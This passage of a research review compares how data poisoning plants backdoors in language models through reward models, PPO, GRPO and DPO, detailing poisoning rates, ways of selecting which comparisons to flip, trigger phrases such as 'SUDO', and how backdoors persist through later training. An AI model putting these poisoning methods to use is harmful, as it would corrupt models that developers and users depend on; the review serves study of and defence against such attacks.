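In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied only the reward model. They tried to impair its safety judgments without harming general chat quality. They trained Llama-3.2 reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons. Even flipping 5% of the labels at random had almost no effect. The smaller model's score on a safety benchmark went from 92.3% to 92.8%, and the larger one's from 94.9% to 93.9%.

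The result changed when the researchers chose which labels to flip. They looked for features inside a reward model that respond to safe or unsafe content, and flipped the comparisons whose two responses differed most on these features. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 510, lowered the safety scores to 83.1% and 86.9%, so the models made more than twice as many safety mistakes as before. Flipping 5% lowered the scores to 71.8% and 75.1%. Chat scores stayed close to those of the clean models.

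Even then, the reward models ranked the safer answer higher in about three pairs out of four. A policy trained on them might remain mostly safe, or it might exploit the kinds of prompt where the ranking had reversed, and we can't tell which from the average. The weak effect of random flips also shows how much the trigger helped Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned comparisons at random too.

### Other ways to optimize the reward

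Much current training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In its original form, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division could make a poisoned reward model more dangerous than under ordinary PPO. Suppose one of 16 answers shows the planted behavior, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the other 15, which all score the same. Its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small the difference in reward.

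In practice the other answers' scores also vary, and this variation could outweigh a slight lead. As in best-of-n, the planted behavior still has to appear among the sampled answers before GRPO can reinforce it. Testing Rando and Tramèr's reward models with GRPO could help explain the resistance they found. If the backdoor appeared with 1% or 2% of the comparisons poisoned, that resistance would more likely come from weak reward gaps or too few samples per prompt than from a general tolerance of wrong scores.

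### Backdoors from earlier training

Reinforcement learning can leave a model's existing backdoor in place, even if PPO resists learning one from a poisoned reward model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model, so that file paths containing a company's name would make it run an attacker's command. They then trained the model on clean data. The backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the command. A backdoor triggered by a rare string succeeded much less often but also persisted, at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% respectively. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted a data-leaking backdoor through fine-tuning and then ran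 GRPO on 200 clean tasks. After three epochs, the model completed 45.3% of its tasks, up from 35.4%, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They explain that the reward measured only whether the model completed the task, which it could do while leaking data. The training tasks also contained no trigger, so the model never received a lower reward for the planted behavior.

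## Experiments that poison DPO

The most quoted result on DPO is that an attacker can corrupt the model by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons. That attacker chose the most influential comparisons to poison, and on two of the three models tested, the effect was about half that of poisoning 4% of the comparisons at random. In other experiments on DPO, one attack had near-complete success with 1.5% random poison, while another had a success rate of 7% with 10% poison. The trigger, the model and the planted behavior all affect how much poison an attack needs.

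### Random and selected poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried Rando and Tramèr's kind of trigger attack on DPO, using the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B for two to five epochs with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices.

For the selected attack, they trained a DPO model on clean data, ranked the comparisons by how much the preferred answer's implicit reward exceeded the rejected answer's, and poisoned those with the largest difference. These are the comparisons whose original labels best fit the clean model. The table gives the clean-reward gap after five epochs. A larger gap means more harmful answers when the trigger is present.

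| Poisoning rate | Llama, random | Llama, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Gaps below about 0.7 points are probably noise, because with 0.1% random poison (about 43 comparisons), Mistral's gap moved between −0.02 and 0.67 from epoch to epoch without any trend. By that standard, 0.5% random poison had no detectable effect on any of the three models, while 0.5% selected poison clearly affected all of them.

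Each selected poisoned comparison seems to have about the same effect as four random ones, perhaps more on Mistral. Selected poison at 1% roughly matched 4% random poison on Llama and Gemma and exceeded it on Mistral. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that 0.5% selected poison is about as effective as 4% to 5% random poison, which would be a ratio of at least eight, but this is true of one measure on one model. GPT-4 gave Llama's answers an average harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. The clean-reward gap with 0.5% selected poison was somewhat smaller than with 4% random poison on Llama, and only about half as large on Mistral and Gemma.

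The GPT-4 ratings are weak evidence for the larger figure. With random poison, Llama's rating fell from 3.43 to 2.93 as the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 5%, even though the clean-reward gap grew. Llama was also rated about 2.2 when random poison was too weak to have an effect, so 3.42 is a rise of only about 1.2 points.

An average gap doesn't show how many prompts the backdoor worked on. The strongest attacks produced gaps of 6 to 7 points. If each triggered answer were either fully harmful or unaffected, a gap of 2.5 would mean the backdoor worked on roughly 40% of prompts. Such a backdoor is still a serious failure, but it is much less reliable than those produced with 4% selected poison.

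The published version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), contrasts the 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for PPO, but the DPO figure is for selected poison and the PPO figure is for random poison. The DPO threshold for random poison is uncertain because the experiments tested no rates between 1% and 4%. Gemma was much easier to poison than the other models. With 4% random poison, its gap was 4.72 after two epochs, compared with 0.41 for Llama.

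### Why selection helps

In log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by βΔψ, which suggests why such a simple ranking works. Clean training has moved the parameters from θ_ref to θ. The part of the shift that opposes this movement is proportional to

β(θ − θ_ref)·Δψ

which is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward. Ranking comparisons by their lead therefore finds the flips that push hardest against what the model learned from clean data. The match is only approximate in a real language model, where the features change during training and the trigger changes the prompt.

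Selection also avoids wasted flips. An unpoisoned reward model agrees with only about 73% of the labels in this kind of data. If the labels it disagrees with are wrong, flipping one of them rewards the harmless answer. Of 100 random flips, 27 would then cancel out 27 others, leaving a net effect of 46. Avoiding the mislabeled pairs would about double the effect of the poison, so it can explain only part of a fourfold advantage.

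More elaborate ways of selecting comparisons did no better than the simple ranking by lead. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried ranking comparisons by how far their gradients pointed in the direction of the average gradient, which beat only random poisoning. When they used gradients to narrow Mistral's top 5% down to 1%, the gap after five epochs was 2.82, compared with 4.57 for the top 1% by lead alone. One possible reason is that training had already pushed the average gradient toward zero, so its direction had little to do with what the model had learned. Spreading the selected comparisons over different topics made almost no difference.

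To select comparisons this way, an attacker needs the full set of comparisons, the model and the results of a clean training run. A crowdworker who labels one conversation at a time has none of these. An outsider might select comparisons with a different, openly available model, but the rankings differ between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, or about 47 comparisons, where chance would give about one. Llama's top 0.5% had almost nothing in common with the other two. Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't train one model on comparisons selected with another, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would carry over. Some of it could carry over despite the low overlap, because a comparison just outside a model's top 0.5% could still be influential.

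Selected poison can be easier to detect than random poison. In a Mistral dataset with 5% selected poison, removing the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison. The same filter missed most of the random poison. Filtering the dataset with selected poison would still leave a poisoning rate of about 2.2%, and 1% was enough to give Mistral a gap of 4.57.

### Longer training, lower β and no trigger

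Training for more epochs strengthened the backdoor mainly at intermediate levels of poison. Llama's gap with 4% random poison grew from 0.41 after two epochs to 3.09 after four, then stopped growing. With 4% selected poison, the gap was already 5.42 after two epochs, and it was 5.55 after five. With 0.5% random poison, the gap stayed near zero.

The headline figure of 0.5% depends on this longer training for two of the models. After two epochs, 0.5% selected poison had produced a gap of only 0.78 on Llama and 0.29 on Mistral. The gap on Gemma had already reached 2.65 and ended no higher.

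Lowering β also strengthened the backdoor in Llama models with 4% and 5% poison, as the theory predicts.

Without a trigger, the attack was much harder. On Mistral, an attacker who selected which labels to flip still had to flip about 25% of them, more than 10,000 comparisons, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves the data with no average preference between harmless and harmful answers, so the damage probably reflects missing safety training more than a learned preference for harm. A developer would notice this damage on ordinary prompts.

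### Random poison below 2%

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that random poison can be effective in DPO at rates far below 4%. They also used the harmlessness comparisons, but started from newer models. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer, and they manually inspected the models' answers to harmful questions. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered prompts at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and to all of them at 2%.

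Poisoning a random 1% of the comparisons had a large effect on Llama-3 8B. Its answers scored 1.14 on average without the trigger and −5.23 with it, a gap of about 6.4 points. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured a gap of 0.36 on Llama 2 7B at the same rate. The two clean reward models may use different scales, but that cannot explain why one effect is strong and the other almost absent. Sanderson and colleagues had also poisoned some of the Llama-3 model's fine-tuning data, using a different trigger, which may have made harmful answers easier to elicit. They had not done this in the Qwen experiment.

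They also studied poisoned fine-tuning data separately. Before DPO, they fine-tuned their models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When they replaced 2% of these refusals with harmful answers to triggered prompts, the resulting backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. DPO on clean comparisons then reduced its success rate almost to zero, whereas the backdoor from poisoned pretraining text survived DPO almost intact. Harmlessness comparisons directly discourage harmful answers, which may explain the difference.

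A little poison in the comparisons could restore the backdoor after filtering, so the filter had not removed it completely. With 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons poisoned, Qwen3 1.7B answered every triggered prompt harmfully. Sanderson and colleagues present this split as a better use of a 1.5% total than putting all of it into DPO. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The split attack used about 23 fine-tuning examples and 425 comparisons, while 1.5% of the comparisons is 638. The split attack therefore used about 30% fewer poisoned examples, so its advantage is greater than the percentages suggest.

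In the same study, PPO with the same trigger and a reward model trained on 5% poisoned comparisons produced almost no harmful answers when the fine-tuning data was clean. When 2% of the refusals in that data were also false, the attack succeeded on the larger models, though not on Qwen3 1.7B. The result with clean data is fairly direct evidence that a reward model and PPO can resist random poison that would overwhelm DPO. Poisoned fine-tuning makes harmful answers more common, so the attack's success in that case supports the idea that PPO resists because the policy rarely writes such answers.

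### Twenty-two models and eight targets

Most poisoning studies test only a few models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, ran DPO on 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tested eight attacks on each model, all with the trigger "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

Fu and colleagues ran four attacks to make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons by using another language model to work the target into the preferred answer. They ran four more attacks to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. For these, they flipped 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for each quality. To make the false labels hard to spot, they chose pairs whose answers were similar overall but differed in the targeted quality.

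The attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the name by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Even closely related models differed, with mentions of immigration rising by 64 points in Llama-3-8B and by less than one point in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this variation may come from differences between training runs.

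Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter one. In Llama 2, the average rise was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion.

The attack's effect also depended on which quality it targeted. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12. The two answers in the flipped pairs differed at least as much in honesty as in helpfulness, so weaker false labels don't explain the gap. Either honesty is harder to corrupt in this way or the reward model that scored the answers is less sensitive to it.

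### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises roughly in a straight line. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, they fitted

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers with a mention and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction. Without poison, this gives about 0.06%. Every additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so it reaches 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 4.5% at 3% and almost 80% at 5%. The multiplier for one percentage point ranged from 1.8 to 6.2 over the six combinations of model and name that they fitted.

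They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behavior dramatically, but their formula suggests that small amounts have little effect. Doubling a frequency of 0.06% would be hard to notice, and most of the growth comes after the first few percentage points. This curve could look like a sharp threshold in an experiment that tests only a few rates, which may be one reason random poison often seems to do nothing at 1% and a great deal at 4%.

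The formula is only a rough guide. At a poisoning rate of 3%, it predicts that Llama-3-8B will mention Trump in almost 190% of its answers, which is impossible, so the growth must level off earlier. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it predicts about 6% at the same poisoning rate, but the figure in the main experiment was about 65%.

Changing the trigger could matter more than changing the poisoning rate. With 3% poison, "What do you think?" raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points, "please" by 7 and "SUDO" by 97. Unusual words and phrases that don't fit the conversation tended to work best, probably because honest comparisons rarely contain them. Clean prompts with wording similar to a natural question can weaken its effect as a trigger. Rando and Tramèr found little difference between triggers in their reward models, but they tested a different behavior and looked at rankings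 rather than finished answers.

Longer training did not reliably overcome a model's resistance to poisoning. Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B for up to five epochs. Mentions of Tesla and Trump were generally more common than after one epoch, but the increase stayed below 10 percentage points and sometimes reversed.

In another experiment, DPO broadened a backdoor without a reward model. The researchers added the year 2024 or 2025 to poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 with the clean years and 27 with the poisoned ones. With 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, the score was 28 and 32, so the model had learned to treat later years as triggers too.

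### Variants of DPO

Several methods modify DPO's loss but still train directly on comparisons. Fu and colleagues compared four of them with DPO on Llama-2-7B, using attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average drop in score with the trigger and the average change without it. Both the developer and an attacker who wants to stay hidden would ideally see no change without the trigger.

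| Method | Difference from DPO | Drop with trigger | Change without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | corrects for an assumed rate of random flips | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | stops widening the gap at a set margin and adds supervised training | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | drops the reference model and averages over answer length | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | 22.7 | 11.6 |

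IPO reduced the effect by about a quarter. Unlike DPO, it penalizes a gap that is too wide, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it is more robust because it overfits less. However, IPO had the largest change on ordinary prompts, so its advantage is not clear.

rDPO helped little, even though it was designed for flipped labels. It assumes that flips occur at the same rate everywhere, but in a trigger attack nearly all the labels on triggered prompts are false and nearly all the others are unaffected. No method in this comparison uses a separate reward model, so the results show how much the loss function matters but not whether PPO would have done better.

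### Learned preferences that don't reach the answers

A model trained with DPO can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still rarely write the answer the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make models criticize AI whenever a prompt was about it. They poisoned 10% of the comparisons, pairing a preferred answer that criticized AI with a rejected answer that gave similar information without the criticism.

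After one epoch of DPO, Pythia-2.8B gave negative answers to 30% of new prompts about AI, up from 1%. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 7%. Yet both models had learned the poisoned preferences. The share of poisoned pairs in which the preferred answer was more probable than the rejected one rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.

Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains only on relative probabilities. The kind of behavior may matter too. A jailbreak attack makes refusals less likely, which leaves more probability for harmful answers, but when one neutral statement about AI becomes less likely, the model can still produce many other neutral statements.

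Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the planted text. When Fu and colleagues planted names in the comparisons, mentions of those names rose by an average of 4 percentage points in Phi-2 and 43 in Llama-3-8B. When they planted the names in the fine-tuning data instead, the average rises were 86 and 95 points. DPO is therefore still harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, even though it has no reward model.

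### Correct labels and altered images

An attacker can also poison DPO without flipping a label. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. They kept every prompt, answer and label correct and changed only the images, by amounts too small for people to notice easily. They calculated these changes so that training on a correctly labeled image would push the model toward a wrong answer about other images. For example, images of green traffic lights with the correct answer "green" taught the model to call red lights green.

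The researchers added these comparisons to about 12,300 clean ones. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, the attack was about as effective as flipping labels.

| Planted error | Poisoning rate | Success with altered images | Success with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump identified as Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Red car called blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Red traffic light called green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

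Random changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the result depends on how the changes are calculated. The attacker needs the weights of the model the developer will train. Changes calculated for Qwen3-VL-2B still worked on three other models, but less well, with success rates between 12.5% and 59%.

Choosing the most influential comparisons mattered less here than in the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues. Selecting at random from the altered images instead lowered success rates by only 6 to 7 percentage points. All the candidates had already been optimized for the same target, which probably left less for selection to improve.

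These attacks used no trigger at test time, but needed far less poisoned data than the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues reported for attacks without one. This is probably because the attacks had a narrow target. The clean data consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about which objects were present, so few honest comparisons taught the model the color of a traffic light. An attacker with 2% of all the data could control most of the labels relevant to that question. To corrupt a model's general preference for harmless answers, an attacker has to compete with thousands of honest comparisons.

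With 8% poison, the planted errors about people and traffic lights remained common as training continued from the second epoch to the fifth, while the one about cars declined moderately. Checking the labels would not reveal this attack, because annotators would agree with every label.

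## Why the reported poisoning rates differ

Published poisoning rates differ for many reasons besides whether the method uses a reward model. The best-known comparison, in which PPO needs at least 4% poison and DPO only 0.5%, uses random poison for PPO and selected poison for DPO. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used random poison for both methods, they found no difference. A 2026 study that comes closer to a fair test found a large difference, although its training settings also differed between the methods.

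### Where the contrast comes from

The 0.5% figure for DPO is Pathmanathan and colleagues' own result, while the PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr. Later papers tend to leave out how each attacker chose which comparisons to poison. Shi and colleagues cite the 0.5% in *SAFER* without mentioning how the comparisons were chosen, and Sanderson and colleagues treat it as established that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO.

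In their more careful discussion section, Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that random poison corrupts both methods at poisoning rates of about 4% to 5%, and that DPO is no more vulnerable to it. An appendix compares the methods with 10% random poison and a β of 0.1. The researchers trained a reward model for one epoch and then ran PPO for another. They gave DPO two epochs because it has to learn the reward and the policy together. The two poisoned models' answers received similar clean-reward scores.

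This test can't show which method an attacker can corrupt with less poison, because well under 10% is usually enough to corrupt either one. The two studies' results at lower rates are more informative. Both studies used Llama 2 7B and the same harmlessness comparisons. After two epochs of DPO, random poison produced a clean-reward gap of 0.41 points at 4% and 2.12 points at 5%, so the backdoor appeared at 5%, the same rate as in Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs.

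The match may be a coincidence. After the same two epochs, Gemma had a strong backdoor at 4% poisoning, while Mistral's gap was 1.63 points and was no larger at 5%. If the researchers had tested only Gemma, DPO would have looked easier to poison than PPO.

### The rates side by side

The table lists results from both reward-model RLHF and direct preference optimization. For most results, the rate given is the lowest one tested at which the attack worked. The researchers chose the rates marked "fixed" in advance, so lower rates might also have worked. A broad goal is to make the model give harmful answers to requests of any kind.

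| Rate | Study | Pipeline | Choice of poison | Model the attacker needs | Trigger | Goal | Policy epochs | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | Random | None | Added word | Broad | None | Under half of triggered pairs ranked correctly |
| 0.5% | Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Selected | Clean DPO model | Added text | Broad | 5 | Clean-reward gap of 1.6 to 2.5 |
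| 1.5% | Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Random | None | Added sentence | Broad | 1 | 93% of triggered answers comply |
| 3% | Wang and colleagues | Reward model, PPO | Selected | Clean reward model or safety classifier | None | Narrow (longer answers) | 1 | Most answers longer than a clean model's |
| 3% | Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, PPO | Random | None | Added word | Broad | 2 | Lower clean-reward scores |
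| 3% | Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, PPO | Selected murder prompts | Clean reward model | Added word | Narrow (murder) | 1 | Lower clean-reward scores |
| 4% | Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Random | None | Added text | Broad | 5 | Clean-reward gap of 3.0 to 5.3 |
| 4.6%, fixed | Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, best-of-n | Added comparisons | Model to write answers | None | Narrow (mention a name) | 3 rounds | 33% to 99.8% of answers mention the name |
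| 5% | Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, PPO | Random | None | Added word | Broad | 1 | Lower clean-reward scores |
| 5%, failed | Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model, PPO | Random | None | Added sentence | Broad | 1 | Almost no triggered answers comply |
| 25% | Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Selected | Clean DPO model | None | Broad | 2 to 5 | Same effect as flipping 50% at random |

Almost all pairs of rows differ in more than one respect, so we have to compare results within a single study to see what each factor contributes.

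### Selection, training time and the definition of success

Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO results on Llama 2 7B allow such a comparison for three factors at once. The next table gives the lowest poisoning rate they tested at which the clean-reward gap reached 2 or 4 points.

| Epochs | Random, 2 points | Selected, 2 points | Random, 4 points | Selected, 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4% | above 5% | 4% |
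| 3 | 5% | 0.5% | above 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.5% | 5% | 4% |

The eightfold advantage of selection appears only with longer training and the easier criterion. After two epochs, selection lowers the required rate from 5% to 4%. With the 4-point criterion, it does no better than that even after five epochs. The researchers tested no rates between 1% and 4%, so where the table gives 4% for selected poison, the true threshold could be anywhere in that range. Some results also barely reach 2 points and could change in another training run.

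Selection helped more consistently on the other two models, Mistral and Gemma. After five epochs, poisoning a selected 1% of the data met the 4-point criterion on both. Random poisoning required 4% on Gemma and more than 5% on Mistral.

Longer training makes PPO easier to poison too. A second epoch lowered Rando and Tramèr's threshold from 5% to 3% or less, even though the poison was random. Comparing five-epoch DPO with one-epoch PPO would therefore make PPO look more robust, even if the attacker chose the poison in the same way for both.

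How researchers judge the answers can matter as much as where they set the threshold. Sanderson and colleagues counted any answer that agreed to a harmful request as compliant, even if it only offered to help. Some of the 93% in the table may therefore be answers that agreed to help but gave no actual help, although the clean-reward scores in other experiments show that DPO also made answers more harmful. The choice of measure mattered even more in the attack by Wu and colleagues on prompts about AI, where Qwen learned the poisoned preferences but its answers rarely reflected them.

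### Triggers, topics and access to a model

Removing the trigger has the largest effect of any single change. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that even random poison with a trigger did more damage than selected poison without one. An attacker with a narrow goal can succeed without a trigger at far lower poisoning rates, as Wang and colleagues did when they made answers longer. Fu and colleagues' DPO experiments showed that the trigger's wording also matters.

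The threshold for PPO seems to fall from 5% to 3% when the attack targets a single topic. Rando and Tramèr report that they poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder, as ranked by a clean reward model. They used 2,127 murder conversations in a reward-model test at 5%, so they had at least that many to choose from and needed only about 1,276. The attack may have succeeded at 3% because it was narrow, because they selected the comparisons, or both.

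An attacker can sometimes choose the poison without the developer's own model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model in their safety filter with a publicly available safety classifier, the attack worked slightly better. It made 75.7% of answers longer than the clean model's, up from 73.1%.

For DPO, a small model might supply the ranking. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ranked comparisons to find the most useful training data. They measured how much higher the implicit reward was for each preferred answer than for the rejected one, and found that Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave strongly correlated results. A DPO run on as few as 2,000 comparisons was enough to calculate these differences. This finding may be consistent with the small overlap that Pathmanathan and colleagues found between the most influential comparisons for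 Llama, Mistral and Gemma, because those models come from different companies and two rankings can agree broadly while differing in the top 0.5%.

### What the percentage leaves out

A poisoning rate doesn't show how many poisoned comparisons the attacker used. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which ordinary users plant new information in a model through their feedback on its answers. In the DPO version, the researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons, and the planted information appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones. The dataset had only 2,000 comparisons, so the attack used 200 poisoned ones, slightly fewer than the 212 that make up 0.5% of the harmlessness data. The result therefore looks weaker when judged by the poisoning rate alone.

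It is unclear whether the percentage or the number of poisoned comparisons matters more. Clean comparisons counteract poisoned ones when they concern the same behavior, which makes the percentage important. A trigger greatly reduces this effect, so the number may matter more for backdoors. Guo and colleagues' experiments with verifiable rewards, where the amount of clean data made little difference, offer some support for this.

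The rate also leaves out any poison in the fine-tuning data, which can determine whether the attack works. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments on Llama-3 8B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data alone had no visible effect. When they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, or about 23 examples, the clean-reward scores with and without the trigger clearly differed.

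### Does selection help against PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that selecting which comparisons to poison makes the poison much more efficient in DPO but not in PPO. For PPO, they rely on Rando and Tramèr's attack, which poisoned the comparisons that a clean reward model scored furthest apart. Against the reward model, this attack did worse than random poison at a rate of 0.5% but better at 3%, where it reversed the rankings as thoroughly as random poison did at a rate between 4% and 5%. From 4% upward, little further improvement was possible.

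Rando and Tramèr tested the selected attack with PPO only at a 3% poisoning rate. They list a second epoch and a narrower topic as changes that let the attack succeed at lower rates, but not selection. If the attack failed at 3%, selection doesn't lower the threshold that far, but one run at one rate can't rule out a smaller reduction, such as from 5% to 4%.

The two studies also ranked the comparisons differently, one by the lead in a reward model's scores and the other by the lead in DPO's implicit reward. With linear models and shared features, these leads are equal, so both attackers would poison the same comparisons. With neural networks, the leads can differ. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between implicit rewards and a separate reward model's scores on four datasets, including Anthropic's. Many comparisons with a large lead by one measure had a small or negative lead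 by the other.

This may overstate the difference here, because Deng and colleagues used a public reward model trained on other data. Rando and Tramèr's reward model was trained on the same harmlessness comparisons that the attacker poisoned, so its ranking could be closer to DPO's. Still, selection may have failed against PPO because the attacker used a poor ranking, and a better one might have worked.

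Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that selecting which comparisons to flip can help an attack on PPO. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 57.1% of the policy's answers were longer than the clean model's with random flips, and 73.1% were longer with selected flips. When the attack targeted only questions with the word "How", the shares were 45.9% with random flips and 70.2% with selected flips. Selection also helped on a 13-billion-parameter model and on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

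They used a safety filter to discard pairs that a clean reward model scored far apart, then ranked the remaining pairs by the quality they wanted to change. Rando and Tramèr chose to poison the kind of pairs this filter discarded. Without the filter, the share of longer answers rose to 82.4%. The claim that selection doesn't work against PPO is therefore too general, although it could still be true of universal jailbreak backdoors.

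### The case for two-stage protection

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists selected poisoned comparisons because learning takes place in two stages, and there is a reasonable case for this guess.

In DPO, the attacker can rank comparisons by their effect on the same loss that trains the final model. A flipped comparison changes the policy directly, and does so again in every epoch. With a reward model, this selection can be equally effective in the first stage, because a flip shifts the reward model's gradient in the same way. The later effect on the policy is harder to plan. Yang and colleagues point out in their work on flipped labels that preference data affects the learned policy less directly than numerical rewards do. An attacker who ranks comparisons using the answers already in the dataset also can't account for which new answers the policy will write.

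Selection also doesn't increase the number of triggered prompts. An attacker who poisons 0.5% of the comparisons supplies PPO with about 212 triggered prompts, however well chosen the comparisons are. If PPO needs many triggered prompts before it finds and reinforces harmful answers, stronger labels can't make up for the shortage. Rando and Tramèr's results are consistent with this. Selected poison at 3% reversed the reward model's rankings almost as thoroughly as random poison at 5%, with accuracies of 29.0% and 28.2%. Of these two attacks, they report only the random one as successful with one epoch of PPO. It supplied 2,127 triggered prompts, compared with 1,276 for the selected one.

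Wang and colleagues also list as a limitation that their attack can influence reinforcement learning only through the reward model. Their selected flips still worked better than random ones. The two-stage explanation probably applies best to behavior the policy rarely shows at first, such as complying with a harmful request.

The main prediction remains untested. None of these studies used the comparisons that were so effective against DPO to train a reward model for PPO, and none trained a model with DPO on the comparisons that Rando and Tramèr selected. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest looking for a practical way to find the most influential comparisons for PPO. Poisoning those comparisons would be a fairer test of whether the second stage protects the policy.

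### The closest study to a matched comparison

No published study appears to have tested both methods with the same poisoned dataset, the same models and matched training. Sanderson and colleagues come closest, using the same comparisons, trigger and starting models for both methods. They poisoned comparisons at random and trained for one epoch.

Their results contradict the idea that random poison affects both methods at similar rates. DPO gave Qwen3 1.7B a strong backdoor with 1.5% poison. With PPO, the same model showed no backdoor, even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the reward model's data and 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data. In their experiment on Llama-3 8B with separate triggers for fine-tuning and preference training, 1% poison had a large effect through DPO, while 3% had almost none through the reward model and PPO.

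The training settings differed, however. The researchers set β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, which holds the PPO policy closer to its starting point. In the earlier example, where a harmful answer starts at 5% and is preferred in 60% of the labels, the optimal policy produces that answer 75% of the time at a β of 0.1 but only 17% at 0.3. The researchers also trained all of the model's weights with DPO but used LoRA for PPO, with a higher learning rate to compensate.

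Despite these differences, PPO could still change the model's behavior substantially. With an unpoisoned reward model, it almost completely removed a backdoor that the model had learned from its fine-tuning data. That was easier than teaching the model a backdoor, because PPO only had to strengthen refusals, which the model had already learned from thousands of examples. To teach the backdoor, PPO would have had to reinforce harmful answers that the model hardly ever wrote.

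The starting model could also explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked at 5% and this one didn't. Their fine-tuning data included poisoned answers, which probably made their policy more willing to comply. Even with clean fine-tuning data, their policy would have been trained less thoroughly to refuse than the starting model in this attack. PPO's resistance to poisoning may therefore depend heavily on how safe the model is before preference training.

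### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model, fine-tuned on clean data, and train the same set of weights. It would save each policy at several points in training and compare versions with the same KL divergence from the reference model, so that a difference in the backdoor's strength could not simply reflect how far each policy had moved. Matching the number of epochs or β wouldn't be enough, because the methods use both differently.

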